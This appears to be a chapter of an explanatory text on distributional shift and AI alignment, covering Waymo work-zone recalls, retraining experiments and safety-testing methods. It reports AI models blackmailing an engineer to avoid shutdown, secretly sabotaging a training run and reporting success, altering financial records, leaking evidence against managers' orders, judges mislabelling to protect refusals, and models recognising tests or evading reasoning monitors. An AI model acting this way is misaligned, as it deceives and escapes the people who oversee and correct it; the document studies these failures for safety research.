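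Waymo's cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis. Potter also cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. For a rough calculation, we can assume these figures cover 270 million driverless miles.

If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance, an 82% reduction means Waymo's cars had 180. If each of the 13 work-zone entries in April and May carried a one-in-ten chance of an injury crash, they would add 1.3 expected crashes. The total would be 181.3, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

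Those entries would still be extremely dangerous. If each lasted a mile, the cars would have had one expected injury crash per 10 miles in work zones, 150,000 times the overall rate of one per 1.5 million miles. The entries would account for only 13 of the 270 million miles driven.

The one-in-ten risk is a guess, but the safe outcomes so far do not rule it out. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. If each incident had a one-in-ten chance of a crash, all 11 would pass without one about 31% of the time. The count of injury crashes also doesn't measure severity. A car that struck a road crew at freeway speed would add one crash to the total, the same as a minor bump that bruised a passenger.

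On the same assumed figures, Waymo's cars also prevented 820 injury crashes, so taking them off every road because of the work zones would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. California's ban covers freeways but lets the service continue on city streets, which fits this evidence. The 82% figure is weak evidence about freeways, because it combines all kinds of road and the public has been able to ride on freeways only since November 2025.

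### Shift or wrong priorities

Distributional shift could explain why the cars failed to recognise a work zone, if similar arrangements of signs and cones were rare in the training data. But roadworks are common. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, made a similar objection about the blackout, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time." Common events can still be rare in a training set, but Waymo has not published what its training data contain, so nobody outside the company can check whether these were.

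The other cause Waymo named, wrong priorities, may be a fault of the objective. Suppose the software picks the path with the lowest total penalty, and its designers set a penalty of 10 for moving close to a fast car and 3 for crossing a line of cones. A car that had to choose would drive through the cones even if it recognised them perfectly, and more training examples of work zones would not change that. Such a system would not be outer-aligned under the working definition. A passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car "started freaking out" as it neared a point where lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). This would fit a car trying to avoid other traffic, though one passenger's impression is weak evidence.

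Software can also learn the wrong priorities from a correct objective. If training seldom required a choice between merging traffic and a line of cones, the software may not have learned how to weigh them, even though the objective would have scored the choice correctly. Waymo has not published its training objectives, so outsiders cannot tell whether wrong priorities came from the objective or from too few such choices in training.

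An earlier recall shows how closely the two kinds of cause can be connected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software had for some time contained features to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, without causing this behaviour. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method of predicting what other road users would do, which sometimes led the software to determine that the car was holding up the bus. The car then moved out of the way.

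The old priority was wrong for a stopped school bus, but the fault stayed hidden until the new predictions triggered it. Waymo had in effect caused a shift inside its own software, because the part that chose the car's actions now received different predictions. Waymo corrected the priority so that getting out of the way no longer outranked staying still for the bus. The remedy may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

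According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars in the flooded-road recall of May 2026 could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable on a faster road and slow down without stopping, so recognition was not the main problem. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes the incident that led to the recall, in which an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio.

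The work-zone errors returned in autumn, but this does not identify their cause either, because the June update had changed both recognition and priorities. The cars may have met new kinds of closure, as KataGo met new kinds of ring, or their priorities may still have been wrong. It is also impossible to tell whether the 11 incidents in autumn were an improvement on the 13 in spring without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

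Engineers could separate the possible causes by replaying each incident with the closure correctly marked in the software's input. If the simulated car stayed out of the closed lane, the fault was in recognition. If it still went in, they could calculate how the training objective scores each choice. If entering scores better, the objective was wrong. If staying out scores better, the software failed to learn what a correct objective rewards. Only Waymo has the logs, software and objective needed for this test.

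## Chat assistants put to work as agents

Developers of language models have retrained their own systems to find out why they fail, and have published some of the results. The most detailed work is on assistants that behaved well in conversation but sometimes badly as agents, when they used tools such as an email account to do a job with little supervision.

An assistant like Anthropic's Claude starts as a neural network pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune the network on sample conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing documents. To improve the answers further, they ask people which of two answers is better. People cannot judge every answer, so developers train a second network, the preference model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and training typically fits the scores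 to the recorded choices with the formula that Brown and Young used for their maze agents. The assistant then learns by trial and error to give answers that score highly, so its reward is another network's prediction of what people would prefer.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a language model handles email for a fictional organisation. In one of them, the model reads that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose him, as did models from other companies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour:

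- The safety training accidentally encouraged it.
- Training for other skills had a harmful side effect.
- The safety training did not cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think Claude 4 behaved this way largely because nearly all of its safety training consisted of chats without tools. They think that when the model read Kyle's emails, it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do.

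In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. The safety training seems to have partly taught the model how the character Claude behaves, rather than how to behave in general. The researchers also trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of invented stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model given only the chat training, although the stories were not about blackmail. They also trained several versions of a smaller model on harmlessness exercises with reinforcement learning, and misbehaviour fell even in the version that had no special preparation.

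That last result counts against the idea that safety training encouraged blackmail. It is weaker evidence about training for other skills, because the exercises covered only harmlessness. A successful remedy also doesn't necessarily show what caused the fault. The coverage gap is still the best-supported of the three explanations, because changing what the model learned from documents changed its behaviour as an agent while the later training stayed the same.

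### Near-copies of the test

The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only transcripts in which it did not take that way. They measured the effect on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
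|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The small drop from 22% to 15% surprised the researchers, because every example showed the right action in a situation very similar to the test. For the better version, they added instructions about values to the prompt while generating the answers, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant in these examples took the same actions but more often explained its ethical reasons. Putting strong cyclones back into the data was enough in the weather experiment, but here covering the right situations achieved little until the answers also contained reasons. One plausible explanation is that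 an answer that ignores the chance to cheat fits many rules, including "get on with the assigned task", and explaining why cheating would be wrong excludes some of them.

The advice examples look much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Yet training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. This depended on the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each one, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, in view. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

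The difference was larger in separate audits, which put a model through a wide range of other situations. Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in the audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall audit result of the experimental models. Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This comparison is rougher because the two models also differ in other ways. Even so, a developer who trains on a test can no longer use it to estimate how a model will behave elsewhere.

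Kutasov and colleagues also tried a simpler change. They added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied background instructions to their chat exercises, without altering the user's request. The tools were never useful for the task, yet scores on the agent tests improved faster during training, an effect the researchers call small but significant. They changed the tools and the instructions together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

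### When the reward is a prediction

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training examples by their scores from the preference model Anthropic used to train Claude. This worked even worse than the selection that gave 15%. They believe that the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated on what counts as appropriate behaviour in these scenarios.

A preference model has to predict what people would say about an unfamiliar situation, and it can be wrong for the same reason as the assistant. The carmaker did not have this problem, because anyone can measure how far a car travels before it stops on ice, so the loss is correct as soon as an icy example exists. Collecting more agent tasks and scoring them with a preference model could therefore reinforce the wrong behaviour. In that case, the assistant would not be outer-aligned under the working definition, even if every human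 judgement behind its reward was right.

Developers also use language models directly as judges of other models, and the accuracy of these judges can change with a single sentence. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, collected 18 transcripts in which Claude refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. They asked other models whether it had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The table shows how often two judges gave the wrong label, depending on what the prompt said about its use:

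| Stated use of the labels | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled "non-compliant" | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled "compliant" | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both rows. In their written reasoning, judges acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label because the true one would train refusals away. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors in the upper row to 6.7%, mainly because the model then usually declined to give either label. Four judges from other companies were wrong in 1% to 14% of cases under the original wording. This does not show that they are more reliable in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Still, a developer who checks a judge's accuracy in one setting cannot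 assume the judge will be as accurate in a training pipeline.

### Principles first, examples second

If reasons carry over better than actions, a developer might teach the reasons before showing any examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, a base model trains on documents that discuss its "model spec", the developer's description of how the model should behave.

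In their simplest experiment, they trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed those preferences. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second leaned towards pro-American positions on politics. Because the fine-tuning loss and data were consistent with both values, the earlier documents determined which one each copy learned, much as the starting value of b decided what the braking formula predicted on ice.

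Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about accepting replacement and not protecting one's goals at any cost. They applied it to two open models with 32 billion parameters and tested them as email agents with a chance to do harm. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left it at 48% and 14%. In a related comparison, adding reasons to a list of safety rules worked better than adding more detailed rules to stop models from reinterpreting the rules to justify harm. One of the models did this at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with reasons.

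Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But two months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a mostly negative result. Korbak and colleagues trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses the right action. They trained a second copy on scenarios in which the AI chooses the wrong action, and left this stage out for a third. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

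On multiple-choice questions close to the scenarios, the three models ranked as expected. In more realistic chats, the model trained on good behaviour and the one trained on bad behaviour mostly scored about the same, and no worse than the model trained on neither. When all three were tested as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one chat benchmark, the model trained on bad behaviour did best. The researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that documents of either kind may make the topic of alignment more prominent, so that a model learns good behaviour faster afterwards.

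The studies differ in several ways that could account for the results:

| | OpenAI | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the documents | AIs choosing a good or bad action | A spec and the reasons for it | Claude's constitution, and stories |
| Next stage | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training | Chats that follow the spec | General chats, in some runs followed by harmlessness training |
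| Effect on agents | None on average | Large | Large |

The absence of safety training is probably the most important difference. OpenAI left it out to isolate the effect of the documents, but Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor fine-tuning alone came close to the effect of both together. Documents may mostly determine what a model learns from later examples, in which case they would have little effect without those examples. The amount of text, which OpenAI mentions as a possible cause, is a less likely one because Li and colleagues got large effects with 41 million tokens. The results also overlap a little, since blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's model trained on good behaviour clearly did better than the one trained on bad behaviour.

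No study has varied these differences one at a time. Li and colleagues caution that the documents' advantage might shrink in the much longer training that large developers use. With enough fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, one of their models did about as well without the documents as with them.

### New failures after the old one was fixed

By summer 2026 Anthropic had largely eliminated blackmail in the original test, so Lynch and colleagues looked for failures elsewhere. They invented workplaces, had an auditing program play the staff, and refined the scenarios that produced interesting behaviour. Besides the mislabelling judges, they describe three cases:

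- Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to a training run that it believed would stop a model from withdrawing consent. It secretly replaced a data file with zeros, let the run finish and reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Eleven other models interfered in secret only once in 220 runs.
- GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a payment to himself, altering records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs of the same scenario it refused to help, or went behind the founder's back and warned investors from his laptop.
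- Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company had published a misleading safety result. After managers told it to drop the matter, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and drafted a message for her to post to outsiders.

These rates do not show how common such behaviour is in real use, because the researchers were searching for it and tuned the scenarios to particular models. They also did not retrain any model to find the cause. Gaps in safety training could explain some cases. In others, the model may have carried a value into a new setting too readily. Claude models acting as judges protected refusals that Claude would probably have made, instead of giving an accurate label.

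Researchers disagree about how well safety training generalises. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results. They had AI agents design training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Both findings can be true, because generalising from one measure of deception to another is a smaller step than generalising from conversation to an unfamiliar job, and researchers can only design benchmarks for failures they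 have already thought of.

### Honesty that the reward does not score

Sometimes the reward ignores a behaviour that developers want. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (September 2026), Feng, Goodman and colleagues studied whether a model admits when it has failed to solve a problem. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that already admitted many of its failures, and trained it on an arithmetic puzzle in 20 runs that differed only in their random seed. The reward depended on the solution, not on whether the model admitted a failure.

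The runs ended with similar skill, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation of that share was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. When the researchers kept the seed fixed and processed the same data in differently sized portions, which changes only rounding errors, the share still ranged from 19% to 85%.

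The same instability appeared with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When nothing in training determined when the model should begin with it, its final frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. By contrast, 19 of 20 runs ended up following the rule perfectly when a marker in the prompt determined when to use the phrase. So the instability comes from how loosely training constrains a behaviour, and is not specific to honesty.

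This resembles the underspecified eye-disease networks, but it can occur without a new kind of input. On the training puzzles, a silent failure and an admitted one earn the same reward. If developers want admissions, that reward is incomplete and the model is not outer-aligned. Changing the objective can help directly here, unlike in the case of the carmaker's dry roads. Feng and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model's behaviour on failed attempts. The standard deviation of the disclosure rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089, but the number of puzzles solved also fell somewhat.

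Most of the evidence comes from small models and puzzles, and some model families did not show the large spread. However, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that these two commercial models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is a reason to measure honest reporting separately from skill, though it does not establish that the two models have the same fault as the puzzle models.

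### A model that can recognise a test

In the cases so far, a test could miss a fault because it did not contain the right situation. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described a more extreme possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called it deceptive alignment. A model has a goal different from the one that training rewards, and behaves well in training to keep that goal. Their argument requires that:

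- the model's goal concerns the future beyond its current task, including the time after training has changed it;
- the model understands that training will modify it if it does badly by the rewarded goal;
- the model expects this threat to end, for instance when training stops.

A model like this would earn a high reward as long as it believed training could change it. Once it stopped believing this, it would lose its reason to behave well. The CoinRun agent also pursued the wrong goal, but without any such plan.

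A deceptively aligned model changes its behaviour when its inputs suggest real use, much as Rule B in the braking example switches formulas when the thermometer drops below freezing. In effect, the model has learned to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, like the classifier that Ben-David and colleagues use to estimate d. Adding realistic situations to the training data helps only if the model cannot recognise them as training.

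Suppose that a model misbehaves whenever it classifies a situation as real use, and that it classifies one in 1,000 tests and half of its real work this way. A developer who runs 500 tests then has a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, although the model misbehaves in half of its real work. If the tests were realistic enough that the model classified one in 100 as real use, that chance would fall to less than 1%.

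None of the evidence here shows that a current model meets all three conditions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. But models do increasingly recognise tests, which can distort results even if they have no hidden goal.

The clearest example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had realised that they were tests, according to the FAR.AI talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate in the blackmail scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The model still did not blackmail in the other 93% of cases, so recognising the test probably explains only part of its good behaviour.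 Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the two released models that were trained on near-copies of these tests. That training may have taught it to recognise them, although this experiment did not examine this.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction may see no harm in misbehaving. In 12 of its 20 runs as a research agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether suspicion made a difference.

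Developers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal state into text. One network describes the state, another tries to reconstruct the state from the description, and both learn to make the reconstruction accurate. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read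 its reasoning.

A low rate of misbehaviour therefore means little unless the developer also measures whether the model recognised the test. One way to check is to suppress that recognition, as in the experiment with Sonnet 4.5, though this may disturb other parts of the model's processing. Another is to build tests from real use. For one of its measures of deception, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had the model write the last reply again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar simulation based on the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Such tests should be harder to recognise, but they cannot show what a model will do the first time it could cause irreversible harm, because recorded conversations contain only situations that have already occurred.

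## Preventing the first irreversible error

When a system fails on a new kind of input, its developers can usually add examples of that input and train again. The developers of the Go program KataGo did this with positions containing rings of stones, and the earlier failures had only led to lost games. But if a carmaker trains its driving system on icy roads only after the system fails on one, a passenger may already have died. An error is a catastrophic failure if its harm is too large or too permanent for later correction to make up for.

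Researchers have tried to identify when retraining is enough, to find worst-case inputs before release, and to build systems that stop or ask for help when an input is unfamiliar.

### When retraining is enough

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "low-stakes" setting, in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He argued that in this setting developers need only a good objective, because retraining handles distributional shift.

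Suppose that a system makes T decisions, one after another. Christiano's argument uses three quantities:

- U_t(y) is the expected total value if the system gives output y at step t and acts as its designers want from then on.
- ρ is the largest difference that the choice of a single output can make to this value.
- k is the delay in retraining. Developers can train on everything up to step t before the system makes decision t + k.

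Compare this system with an aligned one, which acts as its designers want at every step. Start with the aligned system's decisions and replace them with the real system's, one step at a time, as in the analysis of DAgger. If y*_t is the aligned output at step t and y_t the real one, the replacement at that step costs U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t). The real system's total shortfall is therefore

shortfall = Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

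If the training loss is the negative of U_t, this sum is also the difference between the two systems' total losses. Theorists call that difference regret, and they have a standard bound on it for gradient descent. The bound requires a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. With an update after every decision,

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

Here D is the distance from the starting parameters to the aligned system's parameters, G is the steepest slope of the loss, and η sets the size of each training step. Larger steps reduce the cost of starting in the wrong place (the left-hand term) but increase the cost of overreacting to single examples (the right-hand term). The best compromise, η = D/(G√T), gives a total of DG√T. Christiano's target has the same dependence on T and allows for the stakes and the delay:

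shortfall ≤ constant × ρk√T

This derivation holds even if the input distribution changes, so winter can begin at any step. The braking predictor then does badly for a while, but each icy drive changes b, which dry roads had left untouched. The derivation still requires one fixed set of parameters that works in both seasons, and a = 1/14 with b = 3/7 does.

For example, let each decision put at most $1 at stake, let the delay be ten decisions, and take the constant as 1:

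| Decisions | Total at stake | Bound on the shortfall | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | 1 cent |
| 100,000,000 | $100,000,000 | $100,000 | 0.1 cents |

Now suppose that any one of the million decisions could destroy the whole $1 million. Then ρ is $1 million and the bound is $10 billion, which offers no protection because only $1 million is at stake. Whenever one decision can lose everything, the total at stake is at most ρ, and the bound ρk√T is at least ρ because k and √T are at least 1. Running the system for longer makes the bound larger.

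A long delay can also increase the potential harm. Cars with the same software may make thousands of decisions before the next update, so k can be large for a fleet even when each mistake is small.

Christiano acknowledged the gap between this theory and neural networks, whose losses are not convex. He argued that if gradient descent fails to find the best network, this holds back aligned and unaligned systems alike, and that any workable alignment method must already explain why an aligned network is not much harder to find. He also said he would change his view if experiments contradicted it. KataGo is a reason for caution, since it still lost to new rings after more than a year of training on such positions.

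Christiano did not think a low-stakes world would be safe either. So many safeguards might protect governments and infrastructure that any large change would take thousands of small steps, but AI systems could still do enormous damage if people did not understand those steps. Retraining would not help, because people would give harmful steps good scores. That is a failure of the objective, the problem he wanted to isolate.

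Low-stakes retraining doesn't require a system to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because developers score its decisions afterwards whether or not anything looked unusual. But someone has to know beforehand that the stakes are low. A carmaker that has never heard of ice would not know that an ordinary stop at 20 m/s can kill. Christiano answered that he had chosen an easier problem to solve first, and that catastrophes need separate treatment.

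### Searching for the worst case

In 2018 Christiano outlined three techniques meant to ensure that a system never fails too badly, even on inputs from a new distribution.

The most familiar approach is adversarial training, but its search for failures may miss some. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a year of searching would reveal 24 failures. If a thousand copies of the system then ran for a year, and failures appeared in use at the same rate as in the search, the copies would encounter ten more.

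Verification replaces the search with a mathematical proof that no input leads to bad behaviour. Such proofs are very hard to produce for large networks, and they require a formal definition of "bad". An engineer could prove that a braking predictor never gives less than v²/2 when the temperature is below freezing, but would need to know about ice already to write that requirement. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the definition, so that verification could transfer that model's reliability to a faster system.

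Transparency means examining a network's internal workings for signs of how it might fail. Christiano was mainly concerned with failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do harm. Training develops intelligence only in the parts of a network it exercises, so he expected such a failure to use machinery that also runs on ordinary training data. Researchers might therefore find that machinery without seeing the input that triggers the failure. He warned against repeatedly training away whatever they find, because the failures that remain could be the ones nobody can understand.

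Some triggers are impossible to produce in advance. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the example of a deceptive model that could behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The model can check the primes with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to test the model's response.

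Hubinger builds on Christiano's idea of letting the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is such a description, called a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates

risk = P(the situation occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given the situation)

and training penalises the model for the description with the highest risk. If the factors had a 1% chance of appearing while the model was in use, and the model had a 50% chance of misbehaving when they did, the risk would be 0.5%. "Unacceptable" excludes honest mistakes and doing nothing useful, so that the requirement doesn't make a hard task much harder.

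The overseer therefore has to judge how a model would behave on an input that nobody can show the model. Hubinger replies that only triggers the model can recognise matter. He adds that the overseer would be a stronger system built from copies of the model with human help, so it should know about every trigger the model knows about. This depends on transparency tools that the model cannot fool, and on the copies not already working against the overseer.

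Hubinger also considers a model that fails at random with some small, fixed probability. Suppose that before testing every value of this probability seems equally likely, and that the model then gets through m steps without a failure. The chance of at least one failure in the next n steps is

n / (m + n + 1)

Even without distributional shift, a system that has run for a million steps without failing has about a 1% chance of failing over the next 10,000 steps and a 50% chance over the next million. Ordinary testing can give strong assurance only if the system will be run for far fewer steps in use than in testing.

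### A filter for injuries

The nonprofit Redwood Research tested adversarial training on a task where people can easily recognise a "catastrophe" (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes one more, which must not introduce a physical injury. A separate classifier scores each proposed sentence for how likely it is to do so, and the system draws new sentences until one scores low enough.

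The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data:

- Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score.

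For each attack they added, they removed an ordinary snippet, so a larger dataset could not explain any improvement.

They set the threshold very low, rejecting any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This barely reduced quality, since human judges preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one in 49.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss. However, the filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets.

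| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Time to find a new failure with the tool | Time without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 2 | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 2 | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 2,447 injuries came from a random test set of 100,033 snippets. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on that set, where the cautious threshold had already made errors very rare, but it doubled the time a contractor needed to find a new failure. Even so, someone looking for a failure can find one within half an hour in a system that fails on about one ordinary snippet in 50,000.

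In Filan's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler calls the results "a little bit disappointing". He says both measurements matter because a deceptive system could get past training in two ways. It could wait for a clear sign that it has been deployed, which the attacks are meant to simulate, or it could fail at random so rarely that training would probably never catch it.

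Redwood's researchers later regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one of them had found a completion in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, yet the classifier gave it only a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. The researchers suspected that part of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, much as KataGo had learned to resist particular attackers.

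The researchers did not take this as proof that adversarial training fails. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and it never learned to fit the attacks it trained on. Most contractors wrote borderline injuries, so the training data contained few blatant ones. The researchers had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. More frequent updates would have forced contractors to find new tricks.

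A broader objection is that no one can prove a search has found every dangerous input. Redwood's researchers replied that the catastrophes they fear most, such as a system hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false readings, require great skill. A system can avoid such an act by not attempting it, whereas a filter for injuries has to recognize thousands of ways people get hurt. This gives some hope for future tests, but the injury task was too different from those catastrophes to provide evidence for that hope.

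In worst-case training, an adversary has to produce the unfamiliar input before release, and an overseer has to recognise a catastrophic response. The finished system does not need to recognise that an input is unfamiliar.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, assumes that training can't prepare a system for every shift. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in its way. Its training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Plaut wants the robot to recognize that the situation is new, then ask for help or do something safe.

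Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that asking for help can work under certain assumptions. At each of T steps, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes these probabilities, but its objective is to maximise their product, the chance of avoiding catastrophe at all T steps.

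A high product of the per-step safety probabilities is a much stricter goal than a high average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 10,000 steps has only a 0.005% chance of getting through them all safely. At 99.999% per step, its chance is about 90%.

Their guarantee depends on these assumptions about the mentor:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers whenever the agent asks. The policy may be imperfect, but the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor.
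- Advice carries over between similar inputs. If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor would do at x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed L.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of sufficiently simple policies. A rule with one unknown cut-off, such as "brake early below c degrees", qualifies if no opponent can concentrate the inputs on a tiny range of temperatures.

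Without a limit on the complexity of the mentor's policy, any agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose that inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and advice about one section doesn't help in another. With L = 1, the wrong action has an average 0.0025% risk of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps leaves at least 9,000 sections without advice. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

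When all the assumptions hold, the agent can use an algorithm with two parts. The first part keeps a weight for each candidate policy and limits the number of mistakes by lowering the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor a question at random to keep learning. The second part compares the current input with earlier inputs for which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take. If none is within a permitted distance, the agent asks the mentor. This limits the harm from each mistake to L times that distance.

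Together, these limits keep the total extra risk of catastrophe small. If n is the number of features that describe an input, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

extra risk compared with the mentor ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

share of steps with a question ≤ T^(−1/(4n+2))

As the number of steps T grows, the agent's extra risk compared with its mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. But they fall slowly when inputs have many features. After a million steps with one feature, the formulas give an extra risk of 1% and a request for help on 10% of steps. With ten features, they give 52% and 72%.

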